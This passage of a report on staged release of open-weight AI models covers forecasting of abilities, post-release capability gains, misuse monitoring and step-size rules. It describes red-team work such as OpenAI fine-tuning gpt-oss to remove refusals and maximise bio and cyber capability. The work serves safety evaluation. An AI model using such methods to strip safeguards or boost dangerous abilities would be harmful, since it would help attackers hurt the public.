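Snell and colleagues tested a way to predict when an ability will appear using only models that don't have it yet. Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and more fine-tuning data makes it appear in still weaker ones. They measured this shift for different amounts of data and extrapolated to almost no data, which corresponds to an ordinary model given a few examples in its prompt.

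They described the start of an ability with

score = A × max(E(D) − loss, 0) + B

where B is the score from guessing and A determines how quickly the score improves afterwards. (B and E here are unrelated to the safety buffer and the measurement allowance.) E(D) is the training loss below which the ability appears after fine-tuning on D examples, and they modelled it as

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

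with constants k, α and C fitted to the results.

The main test used OpenLLaMA, a family of public models. The researchers fitted the formula to versions saved during the training of a 3-billion-parameter model, and checked its predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which did develop the abilities. They then removed the most capable versions from the fit to find out how early the method worked.

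| Test | Reach of the prediction in training compute |
| --- | --- |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, grammar | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

The often-quoted reach of "up to 4 times" is therefore correct for two tests, but the other two support only about 2 times. Even the GSM8K result is somewhat generous, because one prediction narrowly failed at a shorter distance than the earliest success.

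They also counted a prediction as successful if it came within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the true point, so a "successful" prediction can still miss by a sizeable amount. In a separate experiment, they predicted that Meta's Llama 2 family would begin to solve APPS, a set of hard programming problems, about 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter model, which they converted to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this prediction, because Meta did not train a larger Llama 2. By their conversion, 0.1 nats would be a factor of nearly 3 in model size (own estimate). The factor would be smaller for the weaker OpenLLaMA models, and many of the errors were well below 0.1 nats.

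The method suits weight releases because outsiders can fine-tune published models. If the developer's fine-tuned copy can already carry out a dangerous task, that is evidence about the risks of the current model as well as the next one. But the method needs training examples of the task, and Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may help less with agents, which have to combine many skills. They also don't know whether it works for models trained in different ways, such as by distillation.

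### More uses are different from more capability

A behaviour can also be absent from a test because it is rare. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predicted the most dangerous response a model would give over a large number of queries from a much smaller sample. Their method measures the probability of a harmful answer to each query, even if the model doesn't actually give one. It then takes the ten queries with the highest probabilities and extends their trend to rarer cases. Writing p for the probability, they transform it to

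ψ = −log(−log p)

and fit a straight line between ψ and the logarithm of the number of queries in which one would expect to find a value that high.

The researchers tested this method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 computer-written queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts were off by much more than a factor of ten. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular answer or keyword, which is only a rough guide to whether a person would get useful help.

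All of these forecasts keep the model fixed and increase the number of uses, so they can't show how a stronger model will behave. If a model completes an attack once in 10,000 attempts, someone who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (own calculation). A forecast of this kind could reveal that risk from a small sample, but not that a model with four times the effective compute would succeed once in 100 attempts.

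A developer needs both kinds of forecast. It could estimate the rate of rare successes for each of its models and use those rates as the smooth score in a back-test across models. Jones and colleagues did not try this, so the developer would have to check that the combination works. They also assumed that the test queries resemble the real ones, but people who download weights may adapt their queries to the model or write the opening words of its answer, and the developer won't see this.

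### Which signs should shorten the step

The buffer rule and the back-test give a largest step, S. The table adds a limit for abilities that may appear abruptly. This limit is this report's own proposal, and nobody has tested it on weight releases.

| What tests of the latest model show | Largest next step |
| --- | --- |
| It completes the task often enough to measure, and forecasts have passed a back-test | S |
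| It almost never completes the task, but partial scores, milestones, best attempts or fine-tuned copies are improving | √S |
| A fine-tuned copy reaches the alert threshold | none until the developer has investigated |
| No progress, using a method that gave early warning on similar tasks | S, or the distance at which the method gave warning, if smaller |
| No method could have shown progress | none based on the earlier stages |

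Taking the square root of the step halves the number of doublings, so a fourfold step becomes twofold and a twofold step becomes about 1.4-fold. It also reduces the growth in risk to its square root, whatever the value of L. If the original step could have multiplied the risk by 100, the shorter one multiplies it by at most 10. The rule is useful here because L is hardest to estimate when successes are rare.

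If the developer has good milestone data, it should calculate the step directly and use whichever step is smaller. In the 50-part example, a developer with a 0.5% success rate and an alert threshold of 5% could take a twofold step, which would raise the success rate to 2%, but not a fourfold step, which would raise it to 5.5%. A real calculation would use upper limits, which might rule out even the twofold step.

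One good sign that an ability may appear abruptly is enough to shorten the step. The different methods often pick up the same underlying progress, so the developer shouldn't take the square root again for each one. But it shouldn't dismiss a sign because the overall score is still low. When Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a significant increase in cyber ability over earlier models, Google began testing more often and sped up work on safeguards, even though the model had not reached the company's critical level. Google was testing a hosted model. For a developer that publishes weights, the equivalent is to make the next release a smaller step.

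When no sign appears, the developer needs to check whether its method would have found one. It can take harmless abilities that its recent models have gained, such as finding bugs in practice programs, and test whether the method would have found signs of them in the earlier models. Until it has its own results, a reach of about 2 is a sensible limit, because Snell and colleagues achieved roughly that on their worst task, and four tests on old models are weak evidence for a longer reach.

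Random differences between training runs make a lack of signs of an ability harder to interpret. If one run in ten at a given size would learn the ability, there is a 73% chance that none of three runs would learn it, and the developer would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (own calculations). Developers can afford that many runs only for small models. For large ones, they can at least test copies saved throughout training, including the final one, since an ability may appear between two of them.

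Some abilities may appear with almost no warning. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When biographies made up less than a certain share of the text, a model learned almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. Above that share, it began to learn them, and larger models needed a smaller share. A slightly larger model could therefore learn rare technical facts that its predecessor had not learned, without any gradual improvement. The developer should check how much dangerous material each model's training data contains, and run new tests when that amount changes.

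If no method could have shown progress toward a dangerous ability, the earlier stages give no assurance that the next model will stay below the unknown threshold where the ability appears. A smaller step still limits how far past that threshold the model can land. The developer can train a model with at most twice the previous stage's effective compute, fine-tune it on the dangerous task, and offer it on its own servers, where it can still withdraw access. It should publish the weights only if those direct tests are good enough on their own. If the possible harm is catastrophic and no adequate test exists, it should keep the weights private.

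## Accounting for what others do with released weights

The buffer rule needs a value for G, the post-release gain, because a step that looks safe on release day may become unsafe once others fine-tune the weights, connect them to tools and let the model run for longer. Some people may also use the model to do harm. Improvements and harm both take time to show, so a developer has to decide how long to watch one stage before releasing the next.

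### Expressing outside improvements as training compute

A browser that helps a model answer questions and a training set that improves its mathematics have no obvious common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measured such improvements by the training compute they replace. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores 27% on a test, and 40% once somebody gives it better tools. If a model without those tools would need compute C′ to score 40%, then

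compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

In the earlier illustration, a fourfold increase in effective compute raised the score on a cyberattack test from 27% to 38%. At that rate, a rise from 27% to 40% is equivalent to about a fivefold increase in effective compute (own calculation, in log-odds).

Davidson and colleagues relied on published results and ran no experiments of their own. They mostly looked for cases where a small model with some improvement beat a larger model without it, and took the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's as a lower limit on the gain. Most of the gains were more than 5x, and many were more than 20x.

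| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | more than 20 on some tests | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking it to reason step by step | more than 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Training a second model to pick the best of 100 answers | more than 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times |
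| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | about 10 | about 2.5% | unchanged |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The models were several generations behind today's, and many had no tools and little further training, so there was a lot left to improve.

A very high figure can also mean that extra training compute does little for that test. Fine-tuning one Google model on cleaned scientific papers improved its results on school mathematics as much as about 5 times the training compute would have, and on a harder set of problems as much as about 1,700 times. Davidson and colleagues found some of their estimates implausibly high, and noted that researchers tend to report the tests on which their method does well. They also suspected that combined improvements give less than the product of their separate gains. The typical estimate is therefore a better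 guide for a publisher than the largest one.

### What a fivefold gain does to a sixfold buffer

With a buffer of 6 and a G of 5, the buffer rule leaves a factor of only 1.2 for the step and the measurement allowance together. Outsiders use up 2.3 of the buffer's 2.6 doublings, or about 90%. If the tests were perfect, the next model could have up to 1.2 times the effective compute of the last. If the measurement allowance E is 1.5, there is no room for any step, and a twofold step would need a buffer of 15 and a fourfold step a buffer of 30 (own calculations).

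But a G of 5 is right only if the developer tested a bare model. If the developer tested with good tools, the score already includes their effect, and counting it again would make the steps needlessly small. Suppose the bare model scores 27%, the developer gets 40% with its own tools, and a year later the best outside version scores 47%. The total gain over the bare model is about 11 times, but G is only about 2.2. With a buffer of 6 and an E of 1.5, the largest step is then about 1.8 (own illustration).

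The developer also needs to count each improvement only once, in either G or E, and this matters more than exactly where the line between them falls. A known prompting method or tool that the testers overlooked belongs in E, while further training by outsiders and methods invented after the tests belong in G.

Staging lets the developer measure G. The developer can rerun its old tests on the best outside versions of a model it has already released, then convert the difference from the original model's scores into effective compute. It has to assume that outsiders will achieve a similar G with the next model.

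That assumption could be wrong in either direction. Davidson and colleagues observed that larger models often gained more, for example from step-by-step reasoning. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) found the opposite for scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work. When stronger models built scaffolds for two weaker ones, the average score of GPT-5.4-mini rose from 0.488 to 0.750, while that of Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 0.761 to 0.871. The ceiling on the score explains part of this difference, since GPT-5.4-mini's gain was 2.4 times Gemini's in raw score but only about 1.5 times in log-odds (own calculation). Nearly all of Gemini's gain also came from a single benchmark, and the added rules sometimes made its performance worse.

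The same experiment suggests that a new model can make an older release more capable. With a scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini almost matched the unaided Gemini model. People may therefore get more out of one stage of a developer's release by using the next stage, or any stronger closed model, to write tools or training examples.

### Reasoning, scaffolds and large-scale retraining

The largest recent gain from a new method probably came from reasoning. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares early reasoning models with the ordinary models they were probably built from. It estimates that the gain was equivalent to using around 10 times the training compute, with estimates ranging from 1 to 100 times, although the extra training probably took less than 20% more compute. Training the model to reason and letting it think for longer contributed about equally,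 so each would be worth roughly a factor of 3 (own calculation). The estimate is based on three mathematics and science tests and on guesses about which models are related. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement.

A developer that publishes a reasoning model today has already tested for most of this gain, so it shouldn't include a factor of 10 for reasoning in G. But anyone who published an ordinary model in mid-2024 could not have tested for it, because the first reasoning models appeared that September. Another invention of that size would use up a sixfold buffer by itself, however well the developer had tested.

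Scaffolds have also added more capability than a new generation of models. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared agents on the software bugs in SWE-bench. In late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal set-up. Historically, a new model with that minimal set-up did not match the best agent built on the previous generation. The gap had narrowed by late 2025, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, the test had become too easy, or outsiders had not yet built good scaffolds for the newest models.

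Outside companies have also retrained open-weight models on a large scale. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, turned the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 into a specialist coding model. Cursor first trained the model on more text, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, as tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, according to its developer | Composer 2 |
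| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CursorBench | 36.0% | – | 61.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 50.8% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gain is 8.6 points over the base model's score in Cursor's own test, but only 0.7 points over the score reported by the base model's developer, Moonshot. Moonshot had therefore already obtained almost all of the apparent improvement in its own testing. The gain of 11 to 14 points on Terminal-Bench is harder to attribute to differences in testing. The gain is largest on CursorBench, but Cursor built that test from its own engineers' work and trained the model on similar tasks with the same tools. Converting any of these gains into effective compute would require scores from weaker and stronger models trained in the same way as Kimi K2.5.

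Cursor found that training raised both the average score and the score for the best of several attempts. Training can therefore raise the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in many attempts. This means a developer can't limit G by measuring that share before release and treating it as a fixed ceiling on what outsiders could achieve. The ceiling would be more reliable if, as some researchers argue, reinforcement learning mostly made a model more consistent at things it can already do occasionally.

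Cursor spent 85% of the compute budget for the next version, Composer 2.5, on its own further training, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. If the other 15% was the original training of Kimi K2.5, Cursor used 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot had, bringing the total to 6.7 times the original (own calculation). This doesn't mean that G is 6.7, because the figure is for raw compute on a narrow subject, but it does show that a developer can no longer assume outsiders will spend less than 1% of the original training cost, as Anthropic did when it set its 2023 threshold. Few criminals could pay for such a project, but they would get the result for free if a company published it.

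The need for skilled labour may limit outsiders less in future. *ImportAI 449* reports a test in which AI agents further trained other models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23.2%, up from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 about six months earlier, while ordinary instruction-tuned models scored 51.1%. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) found that giving such an agent more computing time helped on easier tests. On a hard mathematics competition, however, using about 14 million extra tokens led to only one more solved problem, which could have been luck. The agents kept refining their first plan when they needed a better one. Newer agents may already do better.

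None of these figures estimates G for a dangerous ability, because none starts from a developer's best attempt to bring that ability out. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* concluded that the data were too thin to estimate how quickly post-training gains accumulate after a release. A developer with no measurements of its own could plan with a G of 2 for gradual refinement if it has already tested with tools, long reasoning and fine-tuning. It could then check whether its plan would still work with a G of 10, in case somebody invents another method as useful as reasoning (own judgement). If it wouldn't, the plan depends on nobody inventing such a method while the model still matters.

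### Worst-case fine-tuning before release

A developer can reduce G by doing, before release, what a capable attacker would do afterwards. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI removed the larger model's tendency to refuse, then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

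They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. On a set of tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, its average score was about the same as o3's and 3 to 5 points higher than that of DeepSeek's model. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

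Fine-tuning helped much less in cybersecurity. The score on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Every model scored zero on simulated network attacks unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to improve the model's performance, and none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker working offline might be able to make that many attempts, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

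OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded the model did not reach the High threshold in either area, even after this fine-tuning. The conclusion doesn't give the model's distance below the threshold in effective compute, so it doesn't show how large the next step could be.

The cybersecurity result seems to conflict with Cursor's large gains from further training. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding a web browser. In cybersecurity, the original model never refused the tests, and browsing rarely helped. It mainly failed in general ways, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively as an agent. But the team had only a few hundred challenges for cybersecurity training, while Cursor trained on a large set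 of realistic tasks. The small gain may therefore reflect the limits of the experiment as much as those of the model.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated gpt-oss's maximum capability. Their data were incomplete, their tools were simple, and they did not try adding large amounts of specialist text. They also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models. This omission makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it probably is, which is the safer error for a decision about marginal risk. It does not affect how far gpt-oss lies below the threshold of concern.

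Thinking Machines took a narrower approach with the compliant versions of Inkling described earlier, which gave no more dangerous help than existing open-weight models. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says their purpose was to estimate what the model could still do without its safeguards. In its July statement, the company said it had also considered whether the models' handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising them, might make existing dangerous abilities easier to use.

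The Inkling test trained the model to comply, which reveals only what it can already do, while OpenAI also tried to teach its model more. A test like Inkling's therefore leaves most of G unmeasured. The company's statement and model card for Inkling also give its conclusion without scores for the fine-tuned versions, so outsiders can't tell how far those versions are from any threshold.

A developer that has filtered dangerous material out of its training data should allow for a larger G, because outsiders can train the model on that material after release. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering worked well for open-weight protein models but might not withstand fine-tuning. OpenAI roughly halved some biology-related data in gpt-oss's training, but the model did about as well on biology tests as a similar model without that reduction. If a model scores low because it lacks certain facts,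 the developer should test a copy trained on those facts before relying on the score.

These tests should also account for run-time compute, because people can afford many attempts with a cheap model. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, $85 would pay for about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model (own calculation). AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

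### What OpenAI saw of GPT-2's misuse

OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns to learn how people were using GPT-2, rather than how they could use it. It also consulted security experts and officials in defence and intelligence. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) divides those who might misuse the model into people with few skills, people able to build a malicious tool, and well-funded professional groups such as those working for governments.

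Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 in public forums but no sign of actual misuse there. The discussion had declined by mid-May, three months after the first release, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. Developers had built GPT-2 bots for Reddit and Discord, which malicious groups also used, but the researchers saw little immediate risk that anyone would turn these bots into a complete malicious product. By November they had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or documentation suggesting that anyone was building a tool for it.

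This was useful evidence about amateurs, who tend to plan in public, but it revealed little about professional groups, which had the most resources and motivation to misuse GPT-2 and were the hardest to observe. OpenAI said it could not devote significant resources to countering them. It also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, though not necessarily for harmful purposes.

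The importance of this blind spot depends on the harm. Watching forums should reveal much of the problem if the main worry is spam from thousands of amateurs, but a rare attack by a skilled team could happen without any warning there. Solaiman and colleagues also warned that somebody might eventually build an easy-to-use interface that let unskilled people generate convincing text in bulk, and that nobody could predict when. If that happened, months of failed amateur efforts would be a poor guide to what amateurs could do next.

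### What an absence of incidents proves

Suppose people make n independent attempts to cause some harm with a released model, each with the same chance p of success, and none succeeds. The probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 (own derivation). The upper bound on the chance of success is therefore about 3% after a hundred failed attempts and about 0.3% after a thousand.

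Even a 0.3% success rate may be too high, because another 10,000 attempts with the same model would then produce 30 successes. The 0.3% limit also applies only to that model. If risk grows with the square of effective compute, doubling effective compute raises the limit to 1.2% (own calculations).

The developer rarely knows n. It can count downloads, but most people who download a model don't want to harm anyone. If a million downloads led to 20 serious attempts, the upper limit is about 14%. Counting every download as an attempt would wrongly put it at 0.0003% (own calculations).

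The developer may also fail to notice successes. If it would learn of only a share v of them, the limit becomes approximately

3 / (n × v)

With a thousand attempts and a one-in-ten chance of noticing each success, the limit is 3% instead of 0.3%. If the developer would never notice a group's successes, v is zero and a clean record sets no limit for that group. The limit for all attempts combined can also be much lower than the limit for one group. If 950 of the 1,000 attempts came from amateurs and 50 from professionals, the limit for professionals is about 6%, even if the developer would have noticed every success (own calculations).

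Attempts are often not independent either. If a thousand people use the same faulty tool, their failures mostly show that the tool is faulty, and one person who fixes it may change the outcome for all of them. The developer should count such a group as closer to one attempt than to a thousand.

### How long to watch before the next step

Harm also takes time to appear. People have to adapt the model, carry out their plan and cause damage, and then somebody has to notice the damage, connect it to the model and tell the developer. Let D be the total delay, m the number of serious attempts that people begin each month, and q the highest chance of success that the developer can accept. After t months, only attempts that had time to run their course count as evidence, which is about m × (t − D) of them. Putting this number into the limit above gives a minimum observation time (own derivation):

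t ≥ D + 3 / (m × v × q)

The table assumes a total delay of six months. All its inputs are invented.

| Situation | Attempts per month | Share of successes noticed | Acceptable chance of success | Minimum wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common fraud | 200 | 50% | 1% | 9 months |
| The same, but harder to notice | 200 | 10% | 1% | 21 months |
| The same as the first, with a stricter limit | 200 | 50% | 0.1% | 3 years |
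| Rare attempts at a catastrophe | 1 | 50% | 0.1% | about 500 years |

Watching the public record for a reasonable time can support a decision about common harms. But so few people attempt catastrophic harm that the record can't support a decision about it, and the developer has to rely on its tests and its buffer instead.

A larger step requires a longer wait, because the developer needs a tighter limit on the current model to keep the next one within the acceptable level. Under the growth rule, the second term in the formula is multiplied by S^L. If L is 2, the nine-month wait in the first row becomes 18 months for a twofold step and 54 months for a fourfold step (own calculations).

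The developer should use a long estimate for D, because some delays are much longer than the average. If delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of six months, it takes 18 months for 95% of the successes that began on the first day to become visible (own calculation). The count also has to restart, at least in part, when somebody publishes a much better version of the model or an easier tool, because earlier failures involved something weaker.

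OpenAI left about three months between its GPT-2 releases. If harm took six months to surface, damage from the model it published in May would have started to appear in November, when OpenAI released the largest one. OpenAI's monitoring could still detect people discussing misuse, which happens much sooner than damage appears. A developer can also shorten its wait by watching for early signs, such as fine-tuned copies aimed at a dangerous task, shared attack tools and public plans. Any of these is a reason to delay the next release. Finding none is some reassurance, but it doesn't rule out misuse by people who leave no such traces.

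Waiting also gives the developer time to measure G, even for harms too rare to count. Every three months, the developer can test the best outside versions of its latest model to see whether they are still improving. Suppose they gain a factor of 1.6 in the first three months, 1.2 in the next three and 1.05 in the last three. The total gain is then about 2 and rising slowly, so the developer could plan the next step with a G somewhat above 2 (own illustration). If the last factor were 1.6, the total would be about 3.1 with no sign of slowing, and the developer should keep waiting or enlarge the buffer before publishing a stronger model.

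## Weighing few large steps against many small ones

The buffer rule and the back-test give the largest step a developer should take, but it can always take smaller ones. Smaller steps mean more releases, each with its own testing and waiting. To raise effective compute by a factor of R in equal steps of S, a developer needs

n = ln R / ln S

releases, rounded up. The table applies this to a 64-fold rise with three months per release, roughly the interval OpenAI used for GPT-2 (own calculations).

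| Step | Releases | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times | 11 | 33 months |
| 2 times | 6 | 18 months |
| 4 times | 3 | 9 months |
| 6 times | 3 | 9 months |
| 8 times | 2 | 6 months |

Sixfold steps save no time over fourfold ones here, because two sixfold steps give only a 36-fold increase and the developer still needs a third release.

A fixed interval between steps also makes large steps look faster than they may be. In the earlier fraud example, the minimum observation time was 18 months before a twofold step and 54 months before a fourfold one. A 64-fold increase would then take 9 years in six twofold steps and 13.5 years in three fourfold steps (own calculation).

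### What smaller steps buy

A developer that doesn't know where the threshold of concern lies, and keeps releasing stronger models until harm appears, is as likely to cross the threshold with small steps as with large ones. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie in any of the six doublings that make up a 64-fold range. With twofold steps, the first release has a 1 in 6 chance of crossing it. If no harm appears, five doublings remain, so the second release has a 1 in 5 chance. The chance that both releases stay below the threshold is 5/6 × 4/5, or 4/6. A single fourfold step covers the same two doublings and has the same chance.

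The step size affects how far past the threshold the developer goes. The first model above the threshold can exceed it by any factor between 1 and S. If every position in that range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the geometric mean of the overshoot is √S. The last column of the table shows how much the risk would exceed its level at the threshold, on average, if risk grows with the square of effective compute (own calculations).

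| Step | Typical overshoot | Largest overshoot | Average increase in risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times | 2.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 4 times | 5.4 times |
| 6 times | 2.4 times | 6 times | 9.8 times |

Because each release is permanent, a smaller overshoot is better, but only if harm grows with the size of the overshoot. If a model barely above the threshold is enough to cause a catastrophe, twofold and fourfold steps end equally badly.

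### Late harm cancels the benefit

The square-root result also assumes that harm appears before the next release. Two developers could move at the same overall pace, one taking a twofold step every three months and the other a fourfold step every six months. The table shows how far above the threshold their strongest public models would typically be by the time harm appears (own calculations).

| Delay before harm appears | Twofold steps | Fourfold steps |
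| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than 3 months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 3 to 6 months | 2.8 times | 2 times |
| 6 to 9 months | 5.7 times | 8 times |
| 9 to 12 months | 11 times | 8 times |

Small steps help if harm appears within three months. With longer delays, sometimes one plan does better and sometimes the other, and over a wide range of delays they do about equally well. To keep its advantage, the developer taking twofold steps would have to wait for the full delay to pass before every release. If the delay is six months, the 64-fold rise would take 36 months instead of 18.

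### Warning signs lower the chance of crossing

Small steps can make a crossing less likely if something detectable happens below the threshold, such as minor incidents or early signs of an ability. Suppose these signs appear once a model comes within a factor W of the threshold, and the developer stops when it sees them. The chance that at least one release lands in this warning range before the threshold is

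ln W / ln S

or 100% if W is at least as large as S (own derivation).

If W is 2, a twofold step always lands in the range, a fourfold step half the time and a sixfold step 39% of the time. If there is a 30% chance that the threshold lies somewhere in the 64-fold range, the chance of crossing it is zero with twofold steps, 15% with fourfold steps and 18% with sixfold steps. The buffer rule rests on the same reasoning, since it keeps the step smaller than the distance between the alert and the threshold.

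Real tests will miss some signs. If W is 4 and the developer has a 70% chance of noticing the signs at each release, it misses them 30% of the time with fourfold steps. Twofold steps give it two chances, so it misses them 9% of the time if the chances are independent (own calculations). If it uses the same flawed test twice, the second test may not make it any more likely to notice the signs.

### Unknown tipping points in climate economics

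Economists have studied a similar problem in climate policy, where warming may trigger an abrupt and irreversible change at an unknown temperature. Lemoine and Traeger added this possibility to a numerical model of the climate and the economy in *Watch Your Step* (2014). The policymaker in the model learns where the threshold might be by observing how the system responds in each period. The possibility of crossing it raised the optimal carbon tax by an amount that grew over time, and lowered the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C.

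A developer can use the same logic to decide where to stop. Let h be the chance that the next release crosses the threshold, given that earlier ones did not. Let V be the release's expected benefit and H the harm from crossing. On these terms alone, the release is worthwhile only if

V > h × H

With a 30% chance that the threshold lies in the six doublings, h is 5% for the first twofold step. After five safe steps, it is 6.7% for the sixth, because those steps have ruled out the earlier part of the range. The first release is worthwhile if the harm would be less than 20 times the benefit, and the last only if less than 15 times (own illustration). A run of safe releases therefore doesn't by itself justify larger steps. Small steps do give the developer more chances to stop if the next release no longer looks worthwhile.

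H also depends on what people can do after a crossing. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, the loss from tipping depends on how the policymaker responds to the changed climate, rather than being fixed by assumption. For published weights, the loss would similarly depend on how well defenders could respond, and the developer would have few options of its own.

The main problem with using this method for weights is that it treats the absence of visible harm as evidence that the threshold lies higher, which is true only once any harm has had time to appear. Outsiders also keep making a published model more capable, so it can cross the threshold even if the developer releases nothing more.

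### Dose escalation in drug trials

Doctors use the first human trials of a cancer drug to find the highest dose that causes severe side effects in no more than an acceptable share of patients. They start with a low dose and raise it in stages. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual procedure, known as 3 + 3. Doctors give three patients the same dose and move to the next dose up if none has a severe side effect. If one does, they treat three more at the same dose. If two or more do, they stop and choose the dose below.

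Many trials set doses by a "modified Fibonacci" sequence, in which the percentage increases get smaller. *What does a modified-Fibonacci dose-escalation actually correspond to?* (Penel and Kramar, 2012) gives the standard factors as 2, 1.67, 1.5 and then 1.33 for every later dose. Its review of 81 trials that claimed to use the sequence found typical factors of 2, 1.5 and then about 1.33, with much variation. In 16% of the trials, at least one increase was well above the planned one. Under the standard sequence, a 64-fold rise takes 12 increases, or three years at three months each (own calculation).

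The number of steps matters more than their order, though shrinking steps seem attractive for weights too because the later models are the most likely to be dangerous. A developer could cover a 64-fold range in four releases with steps of 4, 4, 2 and 2, or with four equal steps of about 2.8. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the range, the typical overshoot is 1.8 times with shrinking steps and 1.7 times with equal ones. If the threshold lies in the top fourfold part of the range, the typical overshoot is 1.4 times with shrinking steps and 1.5 times with equal ones (own calculations).

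Developers may learn more from trial designs that shorten steps in response to evidence. Penel and Kramar describe one in which doctors double the dose until one patient has a severe side effect or two have moderate ones, then raise it by only 40% at a time. The earlier proposal to replace a step with its square root when early signs of an ability appear is similar, since it would shorten a twofold step to a 41% increase.

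The continual reassessment method uses results from every dose tried so far. The team first chooses a target rate of severe side effects and guesses the rate at each dose. In one simple version, the true rate is the guess raised to a power a, which starts at 1 and which the team re-estimates after each group of patients. Suppose the guesses for four doses are 5%, 10%, 20% and 35%, and good early results raise a to 1.3. The estimates fall to 2%, 5%, 12% and 26%. With a target of 20%, the next group gets the fourth dose if the team picks the estimate closest to the target, but the third if the estimate mustn't exceed the target (own illustration).

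Wheeler and colleagues report that many comparisons found this method more likely than 3 + 3 to identify the right dose, and that it treats more patients near that dose. They also warn that too few dose levels give a poor estimate and too many slow the trial. Some teams add a rule against skipping untested doses. Even so, *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* cites a finding that 96.7% of dose-finding trials published in 2007 and 2008 used 3 + 3. Penel and Kramar suggest that the Fibonacci sequence persists partly because patients, doctors and ethics committees find it easy to understand. A developer that wants outsiders to check its release plan has a similar reason to prefer a simple rule.

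Some side effects appear only after months. *Joint TITE-CRM* (Barnett, Boix and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the method that counts each unharmed patient in proportion to the share of follow-up completed. Somebody who has had two of six treatment cycles without a severe side effect counts as a third of a safe result. The version also never raises the dose to more than twice the highest tried so far. A developer could count recent months of public use in the same way, but proportional weights suit harm that is equally likely to appear at any time. If attackers need five months to prepare, three months without harm should count for almost nothing, but proportional weighting over a six-month follow-up would count them as half a safe result.

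### Where the medical comparison fails

Wheeler and colleagues report that dose-finding trials often accept a 20% to 35% chance of a severe side effect per patient, and they find the right dose by letting some patients suffer one. A developer might treat spam or petty fraud the same way, setting a tolerable rate and releasing stronger models until misuse reaches it, but it can't use this method for catastrophes because that would mean causing some.

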